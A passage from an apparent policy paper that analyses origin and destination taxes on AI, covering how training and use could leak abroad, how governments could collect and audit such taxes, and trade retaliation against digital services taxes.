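The Virginia figure is the weakest. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation Minnesota Data Center Equipment Exemption*, explain that it rested only on the size of the tax break relative to operating costs, and that the 2019 study included a warning about insufficient data. For Minnesota, they used a national database of data centres and compared states over time, allowing for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They attribute the fall from 50% to 24% to other states offering similar breaks on easier terms. The Georgia estimate comes from the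 same university institute and appears in *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary by the state auditor (DOAA).

Minnesota's general sales tax rate is 6.875%, so without the exemption a data centre there would have paid about 7% more for its equipment than one in a neighbouring state that waived the tax. The combined tax puts a developer in H at a similar disadvantage, since $210 million is 7% of $3 billion. If a quarter of the training in H left, as the 2024 estimate suggests, and everyone else behaved as in the first leakage example, leakage would be about 90%.

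That figure is only a rough guide. Moving from Minnesota to Iowa is much easier than moving to another country, which would make the real response smaller. But Justice and Shepherd studied all kinds of data centres, and training is easier to move than most data centre work. JLARC notes that a data centre handling financial transactions has to be near its customers, because distance delays the data, while one that trains language models can be far away. The Minnesota model also measures data centre activity by employment, which the researchers estimated from floor space. That is a poor measure of how much computing a building of modern chips can do.

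Other evidence suggests that tax matters late in the decision. Justice and Shepherd describe companies that first rule out places with earthquakes or floods, then look for electricity, roads and fibre-optic cables, and consider tax only when they have a shortlist. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that trade publications consistently name "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get electricity, as the main factor. *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026), from the Uptime Institute, a data centre research organisation, instead calls tax incentives "a key factor" in where large operators build. Both can be right, because a modest tax difference can decide between two shortlisted sites with equally good power.

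Companies also gain by appearing ready to leave. In 2009, when Apple seemed to prefer Virginia for a data centre, North Carolina quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades. Apple then chose North Carolina. Perhaps the $10 million a year changed its mind, or perhaps it would have gone there anyway and got the tax break by seeming to prefer Virginia. JLARC reports that data centre representatives unanimously said that ending Virginia's exemption would hurt the state's ability to attract and keep data centres, but the exemption was saving the industry $928 million a year, so they had an incentive to say this.

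State legislators have started to doubt the threat. CBPP counts at least 25 states in which lawmakers introduced bills in 2026 to restrict or repeal the tax breaks. Eight states passed such bills, and Maine repealed its breaks completely. If builders now avoid those states, researchers will have better evidence than they have today, but they will also need to check where the lost projects went. A data centre that moves from Maine to New Hampshire reduces building in Maine and leaves the national total unchanged, so leakage would be 100% even if few projects moved.

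### Power, chips, staff and security

Countries differ more than states do, and some of the differences keep training in place.

Power is the most important of them, but it can also push developers out. In the example, if the developer earns its $10 billion over a year, a month's delay costs it about $830 million in sales, almost three times the origin tax, unless customers wait. A developer would therefore stay in H and pay the tax if moving delayed its next model by a month, and would leave even without a tax if F could connect its computers a month sooner. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites estimates that new transmission lines in the United States take six to ten years to build. JLARC forecasts that demand for electricity in Virginia would double within ten years if nothing held it back, and considers even half of that growth difficult to supply.

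Developers are already looking abroad. ITIF names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots for investment and says the United Arab Emirates has long aimed to become a data centre hub. It attributes the search to American opposition to new sites, and there was no federal tax on AI computing at the time. JLARC cites a 2024 estimate by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that the Americas had 55% of the data centre capacity then in development, the Asia–Pacific region 30%, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa 15%. These figures cover all data centres, but they show that a developer leaving the United States would have other places to build.

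Not every low-tax country could host the computing that moved. In *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, Dmitrijs Kravcenko, an economist in Riga, considers whether Latvia might become "a compute tax haven of sorts" if the United States taxed AI. He notes that the country has plenty of renewable electricity and a new 10-megawatt data centre for AI. The largest campuses now use more than 1,000 megawatts. Kravcenko also expects little tax revenue for Latvia, because the patents, contracts and profits would stay abroad.

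Access to chips is a second constraint on where developers can train. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, so a developer may need government permission to train in some countries. If H is the United States, it can stop some of the leakage from its own tax by refusing permission. A smaller country that buys its chips from abroad cannot do this.

A developer can move its training abroad without moving its staff, because engineers in one country can run a training job on computers in another. It could keep its researchers in H and rent a data centre in F. To prevent developers from avoiding its tax this way, H could tax companies based there on their training anywhere. Withholding tax from payments to foreign data centres could help. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would require American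 customers to withhold tax from what they paid the operator of a data centre in space if the operator claimed that it was outside the United States. H could apply the same rule to the rent its developers pay for computing in F.

The developer would then have to move the company as well as the training, and much would depend on its staff. Irwin and colleagues take this possibility seriously, citing research showing that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower marginal tax rates and that higher taxes reduce patenting, especially in industries that rely on highly skilled people. That research concerns taxes on personal and corporate income, and a founder may respond differently to a 10% tax on training, which doesn't affect their salary.

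The security risk of moving is the hardest factor to put in dollars. A company that trains in F has to keep its unreleased model on computers in another country, where a government might demand access or a thief might bribe an employee. A developer that takes this risk seriously might stay in H even if leaving saved $300 million. The developers most willing to leave would then be those that worry least about security, the ones H would most want to supervise.

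### Warnings that investment will go overseas

Opponents of AI taxes often predict that investment will leave, but they rarely estimate how much. ITIF argues that a compute tax would do little to slow AI worldwide and would send investment elsewhere. That implies leakage close to 100%, but ITIF offers no calculation to support it.

In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) of the Tax Foundation argue that two senators' plans could push data centre investment, and wider AI investment with it, overseas because neither plan covers data centres outside the United States. Senator Warner's bill would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment for many AI data centres. Senator Wyden's plan would do the same and add the tax on data centres' gross receipts. They estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9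 billion over ten years and make the economy less than 0.05% smaller in the long run. They do not estimate how many data centres would go abroad.

A 4% tax on gross receipts would take 40% of the profit of a data centre operator that keeps $10 of every $100 it receives. If the operator keeps only $2, the tax would be twice its profit. Operators with thin margins would have to raise prices, and their customers could then rent from a foreign operator. This is another reason to tax the developer instead of the data centre operator.

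The Senate staff are less worried. They argue that construction "is not slowing down" and that a tax at a low single-digit rate would not threaten American leadership. But their plan does not settle how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, which is the point the Tax Foundation criticizes. The staff ask how far obstacles other than tax would keep companies from using such centres.

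Lincicome warns that if Americans block data centres, the business "picks up overseas instead". Leddy reports this as similar to the Tax Foundation's warning, but Lincicome is arguing against construction bans, which are much more drastic than a tax. In the same article he says states should abolish their data centre subsidies because demand is so strong that companies will build without them. If he is right, losing a tax break worth several per cent of the cost would not drive the industry out of the country, and a new tax of similar size probably wouldn't either.

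### How use escapes a destination tax

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI and varies the share of AI servers located at home. When servers move abroad, a tax tied to their location loses its base, while a destination tax on AI revenue earned in the country does not.

Wossnig also summarizes an objection to the American token tax proposals, that taxing domestic providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones. This is true if the law covers only American companies, but not for a destination tax that charges foreign developers the same rate. Kravcenko's prediction that companies would change where they run models and which office sends the bill is also about a tax on American providers.

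A destination tax applies to AI that customers in H buy, so companies can avoid it in a different way, by lawfully arranging for the buyer to be somewhere else.

The simplest case is an imported product made with AI. In the tutoring example, a 10% tax on tokens raised the price from $500 to $510. A competitor in F buys the same tokens tax-free and sells the service to families in H for $500. H's import charge doesn't apply, because it covers AI access from abroad and the family is buying tutoring. Many families would not switch to save $10, or 2%. But if tokens made up 60% of the cost, as they might for a company that writes software almost entirely with AI agents, the tax would raise costs by 6%. H's companies therefore lose more business to foreign ones when tokens make up a larger share of a product's cost.

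H could instead tax the final sale to the family, as Irwin and colleagues would, and charge foreign tutoring services in the same way. This closes the gap for products that are obviously AI services. It does not help with a report on the steel market, an accounting program or a film script, because H would not classify them as AI services and a buyer often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote them.

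H could also extend the import charge to AI used in making a product, as the EU does for carbon emitted in making steel. But H can't tell from a finished report how many tokens went into it. It would have to assume a typical amount for each kind of product, which would overcharge a foreign firm that relied on human workers and undercharge one that used AI for everything.

A company can also move its own AI work abroad. The bank in the earlier example could save its $20 million a year in token tax by having its office in F buy the tokens and run the agents that check its loan documents. This is legal if the office in F really does the work, but merely giving a false address would be tax evasion. Earlier offshoring took years because companies had to hire and train thousands of people abroad. Overseeing agents takes very few people, so the bank might need only a new contract and a small team.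 The agents would still work inside the bank's computer systems in H and could delete the wrong files there.

Finally, a company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers in H, as the bank might. The Senate plan taxes data centres but would leave some of this use untaxed, because it exempts small corporate IT departments that serve only a company's own workers.

The leakage formula does not count this last case, because the activity never leaves H. Suppose a 10% tax reduces taxed AI spending in H by $300 million.

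| What happens to the $300 million | Amount |
|---|---|
| **People and firms use less AI** | $100 million |
| **Firms move AI work to offices in F** | $130 million |
| **Foreign firms use AI to make products that replace H's own** | $40 million |
| **Firms run models themselves in H** | $30 million |

Leakage is $170 million divided by $300 million, or about 57%. If the models that firms run themselves are counted too, two thirds of the apparent fall in AI use is not real, so a government that looked only at its tax receipts would think the tax had reduced use three times as much as it had.

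### What carbon pricing shows

The EU's carbon import charge has a similar gap. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) estimates the size of that gap using a model of 44 industries that buy materials from one another, across 32 countries and the rest of the world. The paper then extends the modeled charge to every industry in the EU's carbon market and lets carbon prices adjust.

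In the carbon model, emissions from making the goods that the EU imports directly fell by 8.84%, but the fall was only 5.19% when emissions further back in the supply chain were included. European buyers had switched to inputs that the charge did not cover, and producing those inputs took more steel, power and other carbon-intensive materials. This offset about two fifths of the apparent reduction. The AI equivalent is a company in H that stops buying taxed tokens and instead buys foreign software written with untaxed ones.

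These figures measure emissions in European imports, not leakage rates. Total emissions outside the EU fell by only 0.11%. Walczak and colleagues describe two other models of the charge. In one, which used data on French firms to compare the EU's carbon market with and without the charge, emissions in French imports fell because firms moved to cleaner suppliers. In the other, worldwide emissions fell slightly. The import charge seems to help modestly.

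Jakob, Marschinski and Hübler (2013) show in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that a carbon price on what a country consumes does not necessarily leak less than one on what it produces. These are the carbon versions of a destination tax and an origin tax. In their model, two regions each produce two goods, and leakage occurs because the policy changes the prices at which the regions trade.

Their example is trade between the EU and China. Using data for 2004, they found that China's export industries emitted less carbon per unit of output than the rest of its economy. A full border adjustment would have reduced European demand for Chinese exports, shifted Chinese workers and factories into dirtier production for the home market, and so increased leakage. The right charge depends on what foreign producers do instead of exporting, which a charge based on the carbon in imports ignores. A review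 the following year, *Consumption- Versus Production-Based Emission Policies* (Jakob, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2014), adds that a tonne of imported emissions does not generally mean an extra tonne of global emissions.

The same could happen with AI. If H's import charge leads developers in F to give up customers in H, they may use the computers for something else. Answering office workers' questions in H is probably one of the safer uses of a large data centre, so the charge would increase risk if developers used the same chips to train a bigger model or to serve customers they never checked.

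### Where the carbon comparison fails

Three differences make the usual range for carbon leakage, 5% to 25%, a poor guide to AI.

The first is the number of companies. Carbon emissions come from millions of factories, power stations and cars, so a few departures barely change the total, but a handful of developers do most frontier training. In the ten-developer example, the first departure raised leakage from 20% to 76%, a jump that averages from heavy industry would not have predicted.

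Training is also easier to move abroad than steelmaking, at least where power and chips are available, because a trained model costs almost nothing to send home over the internet. A steel mill that moves abroad has to ship its steel back by sea, and because steel is heavy and cheap, the freight can cancel the tax saving.

The supply of chips may respond less to a tax than the supply of fuel does. When a carbon tax lowers the world price of fuel, oil and coal producers extract less, which limits leakage. Chip factories run at full capacity during a shortage, so if H's developers rented fewer chips, the factories would probably make just as many and someone else would use them. Almost all of the computing would then leak. But much of it might go to search engines, video services or medical research, since the leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so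 the leakage of dangerous training could be far lower.

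## Whether each tax could be collected

Under a 10% destination tax, the developer in the running example owes H $300 million on its $3 billion of sales there, wherever it trains. If it operates entirely from F, it may have no office or staff in H for tax officers to visit, and no bank account there for them to seize. Governments faced the same problem when their residents began buying films, music and software from foreign companies, and many now collect VAT on those sales. Under an origin tax, the taxpayer's computers are inside the country, but training has no buyer and therefore no price to tax.

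### Registering a foreign seller

H's law first has to count the sale as taking place in H. Older VAT laws often tax a service where the supplier does the work, so a film streamed from abroad escapes the tax. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), recommends taxing most services where the customer is located. H then requires the foreign company to register as a taxpayer, ideally with simpler forms than local firms use. *VAT challenges in AI product development*, an article in The Tax Adviser by accountants at KPMG, reports that more than 100 jurisdictions require foreign sellers of digital services to register. It puts the average standard VAT rate at about 19%, nearly twice the rate H is considering.

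AI sellers already fall under these rules. *Tax for AI*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists separate tax codes for AI services, depending on whether the buyer is a person or a business and whether the product includes a download. Google, which develops the Gemini models, also deals with narrower taxes. According to Hebous and colleagues, it adds surcharges of 2% to 5% to advertising bills in five European countries to cover their digital services taxes. For companies like these, H's tax would be another charge to add to customers' bills.

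The EU has made registration easy. A company outside the EU can register in one member state and file a single return there for its sales of services to consumers across the EU, and that state passes the money on. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of the VAT e-commerce package for 2024* (2025), 5,628 sellers had registered under this scheme by the end of 2024, and they declared €2.8 billion of VAT that year, or about €500,000 per seller. Il Sole 24 Ore's *VAT on e-commerce* gives €3.2 billion for 2025, out of €38.8 billion declared through all three branches of the EU's one-stop shop. These figures combine AI companies with other sellers, such as streaming services and game makers, and exclude any tax that sellers failed to declare. They also exclude American companies that sell through a European subsidiary, because the EU counts those as European businesses.

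American states had a similar experience after 2018, when the Supreme Court let them require online sellers with no premises in the state to collect sales tax. Research cited by Hebous and colleagues found only a modest rise in revenue at first, probably because many large sellers were already collecting the tax. Large AI developers would probably register too, but it is less certain that small sellers would.

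### Finding the customer

The seller next has to work out where each customer lives. Countries accept different evidence, including the billing address, the payment details and the internet address of the customer's device, each of which can mislead. A student from H may pay with a card from a bank in F, and a virtual private network can make a connection appear to come from another country. The EU therefore generally asks sellers for two pieces of evidence that agree.

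Cheating is rarely worthwhile for a small purchase. A resident of H who pays $20 a month would need a foreign card and a disguised connection to save $2. At $200 a month the saving is $20, and more people would try. Faking a location saves less VAT because most countries charge it, so the customer usually pays another country's VAT instead. If H is the only country that taxes AI, a customer with a false address in F avoids the whole tax. The developer would have little reason to check addresses closely, so H would need to fine sellers that ignore conflicting evidence of where a customer lives.

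AI agents could make a customer's location even harder to determine. The Tax Adviser points out that when a system buys things on a user's behalf, it is less clear who the customer is and where the sale happens. An agent on a server in F might buy tokens from a second developer to do a job for someone in H, and that developer would see only the server in F.

The seller also has to decide which of its sales count as AI. In one of The Tax Adviser's examples, an American company gives live language lessons over video, which VAT rules tax where the teacher is. It then adds a practice chatbot, which many countries would tax where the student is. When the company sells both for $50, a 10% tax on AI comes to $1 if it assigns $10 of the price to the chatbot, and $3 if it assigns $30. H can avoid disputes over this split by taxing the tokens when the developer sells them to the language school, as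 long as H can collect from either the school or the developer.

### Business customers and the reverse charge

Most of the money would come from businesses. In the earlier example, they account for $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that H's residents spend on AI, so $240 million of the tax would come from them and $60 million from consumers. VAT systems usually collect tax on businesses' foreign purchases through the reverse charge, in which the buyer reports the purchase on its own return and pays the tax directly. The seller needs only the buyer's tax number.

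The reverse charge works for VAT partly because an ordinary business has little to gain by not reporting. It can claim back the VAT on what it buys, so the tax it reports and the credit it claims cancel out. Hebous and colleagues note that some countries don't require such businesses to report at all. A tax on risk gives no credit, so a bank that spends $200 million a year on tokens would owe $20 million and would gain by not reporting the purchase. The closest precedent is VAT on purchases by banks, schools and public bodies that cannot reclaim all of it. According to the IMF paper, these are the buyers for whom the reverse charge matters most.

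H has some protection against underreporting, because companies deduct their costs from taxable profit. If H's corporate tax rate is 25%, reporting $200 million of spending on tokens lowers the bank's corporate tax by $50 million, which it would not give up to avoid $20 million in token tax. But the bank could call the spending "software" and still deduct it without paying the token tax. The developer's records would expose this, so it is simpler to have the developer charge the tax to businesses as well as consumers. A few developers would then file returns for nearly all of the $300 million, and H would not have to check thousands of companies.

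Neither method covers work that a company does for itself across a border. If the bank's office in F buys the tokens and runs agents for head office, no sale takes place in H. Hebous and colleagues would extend the reverse charge to services that one part of a company supplies to another part abroad. H could use this rule to recover some of the lost tax, but it would have to value work that no outsider buys.

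### Checking returns against payments

A registered company can still declare fewer sales than it makes. To catch this, the EU has since January 2024 required banks, card companies and other payment firms to report payments that people in the EU make across borders. The reports go into a database, the Central Electronic System of Payment information (CESOP). Guichet.lu's *CESOP*, a page on Luxembourg's public information portal, explains that a payment firm must report anyone who receives more than 25 such payments in a quarter.

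Each report from a payment firm identifies the seller and gives the date, amount and country of origin of every payment, according to *The use of payment data to fight VAT e-commerce fraud*, a 2026 presentation by the European Commission for the OECD's forum on VAT. Officials add up each seller's payments and compare the total with its one-stop-shop returns. If a foreign developer declares €40 million of sales in the EU but payment firms report €70 million, officials have a reason to ask about the other €30 million.

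The missing €30 million might come from businesses that report VAT themselves, which would be legitimate. The payment records cannot show whether it does because, for privacy reasons, they contain no information about the payer. A tax that the developer collected from every customer would make the comparison clearer, since all the payments should match taxed sales.

Early experience with CESOP is encouraging but limited. *Early insights and experience of CESOP payment data analysis* (Melasniemi, 2026) describes a fraud audit of a digital services company from the Finnish tax administration's point of view. Under the old method, officials repeatedly asked other countries for information for more than 18 months and never received enough. With CESOP, anti-fraud officials can look up the payments immediately. Melasniemi also says CESOP has revealed cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden,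 but gives no figure for the tax recovered. Some payment firms send incomplete or wrong data, and officials sometimes struggle to tell which records belong to the same seller.

H could copy the system, but it would need the same power over its payment firms and a way to match names across many accounts. A small country with a few large AI suppliers could start with those companies' names alone.

### App stores and card issuers

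Many people subscribe to a chatbot through an app store. The store takes the payment and knows the customer's country, while the developer may not know the customer's card or address. Hebous and colleagues suggest that governments can make a platform responsible for the tax when it controls the payment, the customer interface or the main terms of sale. The app store would add H's 10%, send the money to H and give the developer a record, so the developer could leave those sales off its own return.

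If a seller refuses to register, H can have the companies that process its customers' payments withhold the tax. Uruguay already has designated financial firms withhold income tax on films and music that foreign companies supply online, and Paraguay does the same for digital services sold to consumers. In H, a card issuer would take $20 from a subscriber, send $18 to the developer and pay $2 to the government.

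Card issuers would struggle to withhold the tax accurately because they see a company's name and an amount, but not the product. Google sells storage space, films and AI subscriptions, so an issuer would have to withhold tax from all of them or none. Withholding works better as a threat. H could exempt every developer that registers and files returns, and order card issuers to withhold tax from the rest or even refuse the payments. A developer with $3 billion of sales in H would pay $300 million in tax rather than lose those sales. But a small website that rents out an open-weight model might reappear under another name, and such sellers are the least likely to check what their customers are doing.

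### Why a price is easier to check than a token count

When a developer bills a company $50,000, at least three records of the price exist: the developer's invoice, the bank transfer and the customer's accounts. To understate the sale, the developer would have to falsify its own books, and comparing them with the other two records could reveal the discrepancy. If the same sale involved 10 billion tokens, the original count would exist only in the developer's systems and perhaps in the logs of the cloud company that ran the model.

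A tax set as a percentage of the price needs little new administration. Irwin and colleagues worry that a developer could overstate tokens to its customers, to charge them more, while understating them to the government. A percentage tax discourages this because inflating a customer's bill also raises the tax.

The developer can still reduce the tax by shifting part of the price from tokens to other services. Suppose a hospital signs a $1 million contract, with $600,000 for tokens and $400,000 for installation and staff training. If the developer rewrites the contract as $300,000 for tokens and $700,000 for everything else, the hospital pays the same and the tax falls from $60,000 to $30,000. Tax officers can compare the new token price with what other customers pay, a familiar kind of audit.

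H needs to count tokens when it charges a fixed fee per token or has to value tokens that nobody buys. A count also helps H spot contracts that hide tokens under another heading.

### Three ways to audit tokens

Irwin and colleagues divide the cloud company's check of the developer's token counts into three stages. The auditors move to the next stage only if the previous one fails.

Irwin and colleagues start with a black-box audit, which relies on what someone outside the developer can observe. The cloud company logs the tokens that pass through its computers, and the tax office compares this log with the developer's return. The researchers identify several ways to defeat this comparison. A developer can split the same text into tokens in more than one valid way and report the smallest count. It can also secretly swap one model for another, which would matter if H taxed models at different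 rates. And many models now reason in hidden tokens that neither the customer nor the auditor sees. If a model used 20,000 hidden tokens to produce a 500-token answer, an auditor who counted only the visible text would miss more than 97% of the total.

If auditors cannot trust a developer's token count, they apply a norm. Norway has done something similar with oil companies, using a standard figure instead of the one each company reports. For AI, an independent commission would estimate the average number of tokens per request for each type of model and update these estimates regularly. If a developer served 1 million requests and declared 800 million tokens, but the norm was 2,000 tokens per request, the government would tax it on 2 billion tokens.

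The norm fits AI poorly because requests vary widely in size. A question about a recipe may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent that spends a night rewriting a program may take millions. A developer with many agents would pay less tax at the average, so it might have an incentive to fail the first audit. A norm also weakens a corrective tax, because a developer that pays the same for every request saves nothing by using fewer tokens on each one. Auditors must still establish which model the developer used, so the problem of swapped models remains.

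The last stage is a white-box audit, in which the developer shows outside auditors how its system generates and counts tokens. This is the most reliable check, but it exposes trade secrets, and for the most capable models each additional person with access is a security risk. Irwin and colleagues intend these audits as a backstop but concede that governments would need them now, because nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages.

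Several lines of research have been proposed. Developers could embed a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that shows which model wrote it and perhaps how many tokens it used. Researchers could learn to estimate how much hidden reasoning a model did from the question and the final answer. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can verify the software running inside it, could count tokens without revealing anything else. Each method would have to work even if a company tried to cheat, and the hardware would also have to avoid slowing the model down much.

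Cloud companies are suitable auditors when they are independent of the developer, but Google runs its own models on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues say the same duties would apply to a combined company, so Google would audit itself. H would need its own inspectors to audit Google. Even an outside cloud company may hesitate to report a customer that spends billions of dollars a year with it.

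### Free services and in-house use

A free chatbot has no invoice, no payment and often no billing address. The tax office has to estimate the value of its use by multiplying the token count by the price charged to paying customers for the same model. If the free service produces 100 trillion tokens a year for people in H and the paid price is $5 per million, the tokens are worth $500 million and a 10% tax is $50 million. Each part of this calculation is open to dispute, because large customers get discounts, the free version may use a weaker model, and an IP address may be the only evidence of where an anonymous user lives.

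Users often compensate the developer in another way, by letting it train on their conversations. According to The Tax Adviser, countries have yet to settle whether such data counts as payment for VAT, or how they would measure its value. Valuing free tokens at their market price avoids these questions, but H would still depend on the developer to report how many it supplied.

Use inside the developer's own company leaves even less evidence, because no outside customer can contradict the accounts. An employee may ask an unreleased model to write code, or thousands of agents may run experiments overnight. An unreleased model also has no market price. H could use the price of the developer's best public model, but the unreleased one may be more capable and more dangerous. For internal use, it is easier to measure the computers than the tokens.

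### Metering a training run

An origin tax has so few taxpayers that H could assign permanent inspectors to each. Britain's digital services tax shows that a tax with few payers can be practical. Hebous and colleagues report that eighteen business groups paid it for the 2020–21 tax year, and that five of them paid about 90% of the total.

Large-scale training is also hard to hide. By Epoch AI's figures for construction and running costs, $3 billion pays for about a third of a one-gigawatt data centre for a year. That much equipment draws around 350 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 300,000 American homes, and the utility meters it. Even a company with its own power plant would struggle to hide the building, the cooling equipment and the chip deliveries.

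The electricity meter gives a rough upper limit on computing, but officials also have to know which chips are using the power. By Epoch AI's figures, a developer that declared H100s while running the more efficient GB200s would hide about 43% of its computing. Inspectors can check purchase records or count the machines, which remain in their racks, but they can't count tokens afterward unless somebody logged them. This is probably why Irwin and colleagues concede that a tax on arithmetic operations may be easier to audit than the token tax they propose.

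#### Computing without a price

A developer that rents its computers receives an invoice, which gives H a price to tax, but a developer that owns its computers has no such invoice. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and 30 cents an hour in electricity and building space. If accountants spread the purchase over five years, an hour of computing costs about 98 cents. If they spread it over three years, an hour costs about $1.44. Renting the same chip might cost $2 an hour.

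| How H values an hour of computing | Value | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner's cost over five years** | $0.98 | 9.8 cents |
| **Owner's cost over three years** | $1.44 | 14.4 cents |
| **Market rent** | $2.00 | 20 cents |

Tax officers face this problem whenever one part of a company supplies another, and Hebous and colleagues explain that it is hard to solve when no comparable sale exists. Computing is an easier case than most because thousands of customers rent the same chips. H could apply the market rent to everyone, or charge a fixed fee per operation and avoid the valuation.

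#### Runs spread over several sites

Developers can divide one training run among several data centres, as Google did in 2023 with its largest Gemini model. If a developer does 60% of a $3 billion run in H and 40% in F, H can tax the $1.8 billion of computing on its own territory and collect $180 million, without deciding where the run as a whole took place.

Thresholds make this harder. If H exempts the first $500 million of a developer's training, a developer that splits an $800 million run evenly between H and F does only $400 million in H and owes nothing there. H would need to know how much training the developer did in F to apply the threshold properly. It could grant the exemption only to developers that report their worldwide training figures.

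A foreign company might also rent computers in H without telling anyone what they are for. The data centre's operator is the natural source of that information. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that large cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it goes to training or inference. H could require operators to report customers whose use passes a certain size, as the EU requires payment firms to report sellers. A developer could still spread its work among several operators under different company names, so the reports would have to identify the owners behind each customer.

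#### Telling training from inference

A classic training run is recognizable because thousands of chips work at full power for weeks and constantly exchange data with one another. The load from customer inference rises in the morning and falls at night, and the data center continuously sends out answers.

Modern training includes inference, which makes the two hard to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model so that successful methods become more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use much of the computing. Developers also use existing models to write practice material for new ones, and they run evaluations throughout training. An operator might log all three activities as inference.

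H can avoid some of the argument over what counts as training because its origin tax covers all of the developer's own computing. Officials then have to separate computing done for customers from computing done for the company. They could subtract the computing that served customers from the total shown by power meters and chip records, and tax the rest. The developer would have an incentive to overstate how much computing served customers.

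A destination tax would partly check this. Suppose the developer spends $3 billion on computing to serve customers who pay it $10 billion, or about $3.30 in sales per dollar of computing. It then claims that $1 billion of its own research was also work for customers.

| Who the developer says it served | Origin tax saved | Extra destination tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Paying customers in H** | $100 million | About $330 million |
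| **Paying customers in F** | $100 million | Nothing |
| **Free users anywhere** | $100 million | Nothing, unless H taxes free tokens |

Inventing customers in H would cost a developer more than it saved. Inventing customers in F would be profitable, but the developer would have to show bank receipts for about $3.3 billion of fake sales. Free use is harder to verify because it leaves no payments to check. A government with either tax would therefore have good reason to require reliable logs of free use, whether or not it taxed free services.

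### US retaliation against digital services taxes

A government can have the records and still find the tax too costly to collect. Digital services taxes are the closest test because they tax foreign technology companies, mostly American, based on where their users are. Their rates are usually between 2% and 5%, and most apply only to very large groups. Britain's covers groups with at least £500 million of worldwide revenue from the taxed services and more than £25 million from British users.

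Hebous and colleagues set out where nine of these taxes stood in mid-2026.

| Country | Rate | Position |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria** | 5% | In force |
| **France, Italy, Spain** | 3% | In force |
| **Britain, Nepal** | 2% | In force |
| **Türkiye** | 5% | In force, falling to 2.5% in January 2027 |
| **Canada** | 3% | Halted |
| **India** | 2% | Repealed in August 2024 |

Canada halted its digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. India also dropped a separate levy on online advertising in April 2025. The European countries kept their taxes, and others were considering new ones. On 26 June 2026, Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax on American companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services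 tax* (2026). The tariff would override existing trade deals and take effect immediately.

Trump probably could not have acted so fast. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he imposed under an emergency powers law, and the law he turned to next allows tariffs for only 150 days. A slower route is still open under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the government impose tariffs after an investigation finds that a country's policies are unreasonable and burden American trade. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2026) made such findings against 14 economies in November over excess manufacturing capacity. It also investigated several digital services taxes under the same law during Trump's first term.

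By May 2026, nine trading partners had also signed agreements with the United States not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact", Hebous and colleagues report. They are Malaysia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ecuador. Argentina is the kind of country that supporters of token taxes want to help. A token tax there would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers even if the law never mentioned nationality, so the United States could argue that it discriminates in fact.

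The form of the tax might affect that argument. During international negotiations on digital taxation, countries did not count generally applicable fixed charges per transaction, such as a fee per download, as digital services taxes. A fixed fee per token on every developer would look more like those charges than a percentage of revenue with a high threshold, which would look very much like a digital services tax. H would have to choose between the percentage, which is easier to audit, and the fixed fee, which is easier to defend in a trade dispute.

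A government could also try to justify the tax by the harm it prevents. Hebous and colleagues accept that harm, such as addiction, could in principle justify a levy on particular digital activities. That defence would be stronger if H taxed its own developers at the same rate and taxed dangerous models more heavily, and weaker if H had no developers and used the money for general spending.

A study done before France's digital services tax began predicted that consumers would bear about 55% of the cost, businesses using the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. Hebous and colleagues find that imports of digital services fell relative to other services in countries that adopted such taxes, although they cannot determine exactly who bore the cost. This is a failure for a government that wanted to tax the companies' profits, but it would suggest that a tax meant to reduce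 risk was working, provided that risky use fell along with the rest.

Hebous and colleagues prefer VAT to digital services taxes. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation likewise told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to digital services that their laws don't yet cover. VAT is easier to defend because it taxes all consumption, and the system for collecting it already exists. But businesses reclaim VAT, so it would have the same weakness as an exemption for business customers. H could deny businesses the credit and still use the VAT system's registrations, returns and payment checks, but that would again be a separate AI tax, and other governments would probably treat it as one.

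An origin tax is much less likely to start such a dispute, because H taxes computing on its own territory and foreign companies can avoid the tax by training elsewhere. This mainly benefits the United States and China, since few other countries have much frontier training to tax.

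## Whether a tax in one market changes models built for all markets

A tax on the AI that H's residents buy may also affect laboratories abroad. A developer pays to train a model once and then sells it everywhere. If H's tax lowers expected earnings, the developer may train less, which would also affect customers in F who never pay the tax. H could also charge a lower rate on safer models, and the developer might then make the safer model its standard version worldwide. The size of both effects depends largely on how much of the developer's business is in H.

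### How much each tax cuts training

Suppose a developer that spends *I* on training earns total sales of

*sales* = *A* × *I*<sup>0.3</sup>

where *A* stands for everything else that affects sales. The exponent means that doubling the training budget raises sales by about 23%, so each extra dollar of training adds less than the one before. The developer stops when the last dollar of training brings in exactly one dollar of sales. In the running example, with $3 billion of training and $10 billion of sales, the last dollar brings in 0.3 × 10 ÷ 3 = $1. The developer would therefore choose a budget of $3 billion if there were no tax.

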